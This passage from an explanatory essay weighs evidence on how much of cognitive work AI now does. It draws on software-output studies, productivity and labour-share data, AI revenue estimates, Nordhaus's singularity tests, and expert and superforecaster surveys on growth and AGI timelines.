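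The count of releases may understate the gain, since one release can contain far more new features than another. So Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if some of the new apps are better.

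The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. The developers who adopted each tool may have been about to start busier projects anyway. Matching and tests with non-AI tools reduce this problem but can't remove it.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found an even larger gap between how much AI writes and how much output rises. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States, and this raised developers' quarterly output of code by 3.6%.

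That study came out in January 2026, and usage has grown sharply since. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is about 14 times the 2025 pace, but there is no sign of 14 times as much new software worth using.

### Firms, working hours and young workers

Machines do much less outside software. In July 2026, 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. That figure counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has automated its accounts, so working hours are a better measure of how much AI is used. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of American working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it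 every day.

These hours allow a rough estimate of the labour measure. If people get twice as much done in the 5.7 of every 100 working hours when they use AI, machines are doing the work of another 5.7 hours. The table repeats this calculation for the gain at He and colleagues' company and the gain Anthropic's staff reported. The last column assumes that half of all working hours are cognitive work and that people use AI only in those hours.

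| Output while using AI | Machine share of all work | Machine share of cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46 times as high | 2.6% | 5% |
| 2 times as high | 5.4% | 10% |
| 4 times as high | 15% | 25% |

The estimate leaves out older software and agents that run unattended, and people surely use AI for more hours now than in mid-2025. But to reach Buhler's 99.9%, people would have to use AI in every hour of cognitive labor and get a thousand hours' worth of work done in each.

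The clearest sign of harm to workers is among the young. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their Stanford "canaries" study. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, was 19% below that of their peers. They also rule out widespread displacement at the start of the update's title.

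AI could cause such a gap by doing the simple tasks that firms used to give to beginners. Daniotti and colleagues found that AI mainly benefits experienced developers, which supports this explanation, but He and colleagues found similar gains at every level of seniority.

There are other explanations. Technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic, and then rising interest rates made expansion more expensive. Firms that want to shrink usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which most affects people looking for their first job. Firms may also be hiring fewer junior staff because they expect AI to do the work later. Comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupation doesn't rule out these explanations, because an ordinary hiring freeze would produce the same pattern.

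The wider labour market looks calm. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that American employers hired 5.4 million people in September and laid off 1.6 million. Both figures were little changed, while the number of people who quit rose.

### Productivity since 2024

The Tribune's headline figure comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures output per hour of work in businesses outside farming. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and over the full year it rose 2.1%. It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

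If AI had caused all of that extra 0.7 points a year, it would already be contributing more to growth than steam did at its peak, but the timing doesn't suggest that AI is the main force. The faster period began three years before ChatGPT came out, and productivity growth has recently slowed while the use of AI multiplied. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports revised growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, and growth then slowed to 2.1%. AI may still have helped, because growth might have slowed more without it.

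Brynjolfsson made the optimistic case in February (Fortune, 2026). He thinks a new technology first lowers measured productivity because firms spend time on training and reorganisation that statisticians don't count as output. The benefits come later, and he believes American firms have started to see them. This fits the long delay before electrification made factories more productive. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, points out that output in information and communication technology rose in late 2025 even as employment there fell. He infers that AI was contributing substantially to productivity.

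*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against basing policy on this reading. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the federal budget, assumed for the first time that AI would raise output per worker. If it doesn't, tax revenue will fall short of the forecast. Brynjolfsson's theory is also hard to refute while the productivity figures are ordinary, because it is consistent with weak growth while firms are still investing and with strong growth once those investments start to raise output.

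Workers are getting a smaller share of what they produce. Hourly pay, after inflation, rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about half as fast as output per hour. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This resembles Engels' pause, but AI can't have started the shift, because capital's share of American income has been rising since about 1990.

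### What people pay for machine thinking

In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Together the figures total about $135 billion. Both project recent sales over a full year, and neither has been audited. Because both companies are growing fast, the figures are well above what customers paid over the past twelve months.

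David Gilmore, who proposed the thought-hour, roughly estimated that the world's knowledge work is worth $25 trillion a year. Measured by value, the machines' share is $135 billion of that, or 0.5%.

Gilmore's figure is a guess, but we can calculate others. Buhler attributes half of the $120 trillion world economy to cognitive work. Part of that $60 trillion goes to the owners of capital. If workers everywhere got the American share of 53%, pay for cognitive work would be about $32 trillion, and the machine share would be 0.4%. If cognitive work includes only what people could do remotely, perhaps a third of the economy by Jones and Tonetti's estimate, pay would be about $21 trillion and the machine share 0.6%. The revenue figure leaves out Google, Microsoft, the Chinese companies and all others, but even if including them doubled the total, the machine share would be only about 1%.

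The value share understates how much people use AI, because falling prices hold spending down. If the price fell tenfold while use rose tenfold, the share would stay at 0.5%. Customers can also gain much more than they pay. The company in He and colleagues' paper spent about $10,000 a year on AI for output that would otherwise have taken 46% more developer time, which would cost $69,000 at the assumed salary.

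By this measure, Buhler's forecast would require an extraordinary change in the economy. If people still earned $25 trillion a year for cognitive work, machine thinking would have to bring in 999 times as much to make up 99.9% of the total. That is about 200 times today's world economy. Otherwise, pay for human thinking would have to collapse. A forecaster who expects neither outcome must be measuring thinking by something other than money.

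Investors are betting that the share will rise. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025 and are forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if investors expect a possible boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This calculation reflects investors' beliefs, and investors have been wrong about new technologies before.

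### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

If an economic singularity were approaching, several signs of it should appear in national statistics at once. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed tests for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines a singularity as a point when improvements in information technology make economic growth rise rapidly and keep rising. To date it, he used the year when growth passes 20%.

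He simulated an economy to show how it could happen. The number of workers is fixed, computers and software improve by 10% a year, and firms can easily replace labour with them (an elasticity of substitution of 1.25). Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also grow, by 200% a year in year 80, although nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

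A working draft, Nordhaus (2017), describes six tests on American data:

1. *Can capital easily replace labour?* A singularity needs an elasticity above 1. Studies put it close to 1, so the result was ambiguous.
2. *Is productivity growth rising?* It should, though other causes could raise it too. Growth in total factor productivity, the part that more workers and more capital don't explain, peaked in the 1950s and was only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. The result was negative.
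3. *Is capital's share of income rising?* As machines replace workers, it should approach 100%. It had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, which is weakly positive. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when the share reaches 80%, and at the recent pace that would happen around 2100.
4. *Is capital growing ever faster than output?* It should, because the machines multiply and improve. The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960, so the result was negative.
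5. *Is information capital, meaning computers, software and the like, a growing part of all capital?* It was, but so slowly that a singularity was more than a century away.
6. *Are the statistics missing the gains?* If computers were improving much more than official figures show, the industries that use them should have unexplained productivity growth. Nordhaus found no broad rise, so this was negative.

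He also tested whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that get cheaper. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share. Information technology was an exception, as its share grew while its prices fell. Buhler's argument from prices holds only if thinking follows the same pattern as information technology.

*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, updates tests 2, 3 and 5 with monthly readings. The lab drops tests 1 and 6 because nobody publishes regular estimates for them, and test 4 because it thinks the ratio of capital to output could move either way. The ratio might rise if capital accumulates before automation raises output much, but it should fall once machines can produce more machines, because each unit of capital should then yield more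 output.

The lab adds measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to twelve. It compares each with the range expected from its behaviour up to 2019. A reading above 80% of that range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% counts as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, including growth in output and in both measures of productivity. Four showed mild evidence and two strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

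The two indicators with strong readings are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both have been rising for a long time. The lab centres its normal range on each indicator's 2010 level, so a trend that began before modern AI and continued can count as strong evidence. This method suits Nordhaus's aim of testing whether the economy is slowly changing character, but it is of little use for judging whether language models have changed anything.

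The newest figures hardly change Nordhaus's dates. Labour's share is 53.0%, which leaves 47% for everything else. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, that 47% would reach 80% in about 70 years, in the late 2090s. For AI to bring that date forward, capital's share would have to start rising much faster than it did before language models existed.

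## What surveyed experts and forecasters expect

Nordhaus could date a singularity only by extending old trends. Another approach is to ask people who study AI or the economy for numerical forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done about once a month since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. They also surveyed about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

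### AI against electricity and the printing press

The institute asked panellists for the probability that AI would reach each level of a scale from the writer Nate Silver's book *On the Edge* by the end of 2040. The scale measures "net impact on human society as compared to the impact of past technological events". The levels run from 5, for something like a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to 10, for something like the rise of humans.

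Panellists answered in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The table shows the average probabilities from the later round, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The bottom row is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
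| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, of the millennium | Printing press, Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 8, of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards, video recorders | 30% | 34.5% |

Experts see about a one in three chance that AI will at least match the Industrial Revolution by 2040. Hassabis makes the bolder claim that AI will be ten times bigger. Silver's scale is logarithmic by his own definition, which thezvi quotes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, Hassabis's claim puts AI at level 10, to which experts give an 11% chance.

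The deadline of the end of 2040 probably lowers the answers, because ChatGPT will have been out for only 18 years by then. In 1787, 18 years after Watt's patent, steam was adding only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British growth, so a panel judging the steam engine then might have ranked its impact with that of the video recorder.

Among people who answered both rounds, the average expected level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. One expert in the first round thought "technology of the century" most likely but could imagine AI repeating the Industrial Revolution "by trading electrical energy for intellect", which is close to Buhler's argument.

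### Growth if AI advances quickly

Silver's scale has no unit of impact, so forecasts of economic growth are easier to test. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected growth forecasts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast American growth overall, and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

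On average, economists gave a 39% chance to a "slow" scenario for AI progress, 47% to a "moderate" one and 14% to a "rapid" one. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

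| Median forecast of yearly growth | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2045–49 (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3% to 9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5% to 7.1%) |

The percentiles are also medians, so the typical AI expert sees a 10% chance of growth above 9.3% in the late 2040s if AI advances rapidly.

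The overall forecasts imply little change from the American economy's recent growth of about 2.4% a year, though most official and private forecasters expect growth to slow to around 2%. Under the rapid scenario, economists' median forecast is about 3.5% a year, half the 7% implied by the mildest reading of "ten times bigger". No group's median is close to 30%.

It is harder to say how likely these people think explosive growth is, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they combined each group's forecasts into a single distribution. Some AI experts had forecast growth well above that, so the published distributions don't distinguish a forecast of 12% from one of 40%.

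In the written reasons for their forecasts, economists most often pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. A count of tokens or chips leaves out most of these factors, which is one good reason to ask people for their judgement.

But the economists and the theorists of explosive growth were answering somewhat different questions. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually explodes if machines do every task and fades if people keep 3% of tasks forever. A scenario in which AI surpasses people at "most" tasks is consistent with either outcome. Explosive growth in the models also requires machine labour to become cheap and plentiful, whereas the rapid scenario requires only that it cost no more than human labour.

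### What the forecasts imply for pay and jobs

Nobody in these surveys forecast the machine share of thinking, but their forecasts of labour's share of income imply an upper limit on it under the value measure. For 2050 under the rapid scenario, the median forecast of labour's share is 45% among economists and 40% among AI experts, down from about 55% now. If it falls to 40% and half of that pays for cognitive work, human thinkers would earn 20% of all income. Even if all of the remaining 60% paid for machine thinking, machines would earn three times as much as human thinkers. That would be 75% of the income paid for thinking, far below Buhler's 99.9%.

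Under the rapid scenario, economists expect white-collar jobs to stay at about 20% of the workforce in 2050 and blue-collar jobs to fall from 13% to 8%. Kording and Marinescu predict the reverse, with AI pushing people out of desk jobs and into physical ones. The scenario includes capable robots, which explains the blue-collar losses, but it is odd that desk work would hold its share once machines do most of it better than people. New kinds of desk work might appear, but some respondents may also not have fully imagined the scenario. Karger and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the growth forecasts, because the survey displayed historical data prominently and respondents may have stuck too close to it.

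Economists' median forecast for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 is 58% overall and 55% under the rapid scenario, down from 62.6% in early 2025. Their combined distribution also allows for a much worse outcome, with about a one-in-seven chance that the share falls below 45% under the rapid scenario, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

### Disagreement about economics

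It would be natural to assume that people who forecast low growth simply don't believe in the AI. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement was indeed about future AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 into its sources:

- 79% is each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
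- 16% is disagreement between economists about growth within a given scenario.
- 5% is each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, weighted by how much it matters for growth.
- 0.3% is disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen, weighted in the same way.

Economists who agree about AI can still disagree about its effect on the economy, and disagreement about the economic effect contributes about 50 times as much to the spread of forecasts as disagreement about AI does. Some of the disagreement about the economy may actually be about AI, since two people can picture different machines when they read "rapid". Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents interpreted the scenarios in similar ways in their written reasons.

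### When machines match people at cognitive work

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

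The median expert gives an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also say 80%, with a median of 2047.

Because of that "if", experts think AGI becomes as likely as not only after 2050. Multiplying the two medians gives a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is rough, because the two medians may come from different people.

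In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, published 2042 as the date for a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks. The median date in its earlier survey of 2,778 researchers was 2047, as Karger and colleagues note. When asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, respondents to that earlier survey gave a median of 2116. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so a change of wording moved the median by about 70 years.

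The AI Futures Project gives far earlier dates. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027 and the best people at all cognitive work by the end of that year. Definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The scenario describes systems inside one company, while the LEAP question requires a product that covers every desk job and agreement from a majority of experts that it does. The scenario is also one possible path, not a median forecast. But even a generous allowance for testing, sales and slow agreement among panellists wouldn't account for 23 years, so the two groups must also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

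The definitions also affect what a forecast date for AGI means for the economy. An AI lawyer that costs five times as much as a human one could count towards AGI and still win few clients. Buhler's forecast depends on machine thinking becoming cheap, which might happen well after AGI by this definition or, for most ordinary work, well before it.

### Who answers, and why they might try

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3%) completed the survey, partly because it took about eight hours. The economists who finished were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two were from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting the answers by experience and continent hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for differences in how interested people already were in AI.

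LEAP pays experts about $167 a survey, plus prizes for accuracy. It scores yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say 30%, and 0.25 if they say 10% or 50%. Panellists therefore minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, as long as there is an outcome to score. Few can expect to receive a prize for a forecast about 2100. Where no good data exist, the institute plans to score forecasts against the panel's own estimates on the date in question, so panellists are partly predicting one another's answers.

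Confusion between these two kinds of question affected an early headline result. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, but Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by then. A panellist certain that progress would fall just short of rapid could still answer 23%, if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a forum post announcing the panel, the institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out.

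### The record so far

The panel has underestimated AI's progress on tests of ability. In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2030, up from a best score of 19% at the time. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated.

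The official result could still be misleading because the survey's rules call for the original version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI has since corrected errors in 42% of all the problems, so the original version might mark some correct answers wrong.

Programming forecasts have also become outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test. It also reports that AI outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

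In the spring 2026 survey, experts forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which is stricter than the usual 50%. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The same experts expect AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expect it in 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight requires about 1.4 doublings. That would take under six months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, or under ten months at the older pace of one every seven. Unless progress slows sharply, AI will reach eight hours by about early 2027.

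This record is somewhat unfair to the panel, because forecasts that are too low can be proven wrong early. If AI in 2026 passes the level forecast for 2030, the error is clear immediately, while a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until 2030. Bold past forecasts, such as Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine, took decades to be proven wrong. This objection applies less to forecasts for 2026 itself, and even there AI came within 20 minutes of the experts' year-end METR figure with more than seven months left.

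If experts keep underestimating AI, the rapid scenario is more likely than the 14% chance economists gave it. But even if they were certain of it, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5%. LEAP members surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but forecast much the same growth. For growth to reach 30%, economists would have to be badly wrong about how an economy responds to capable machines, which is possible even if they predicted the test scores well.
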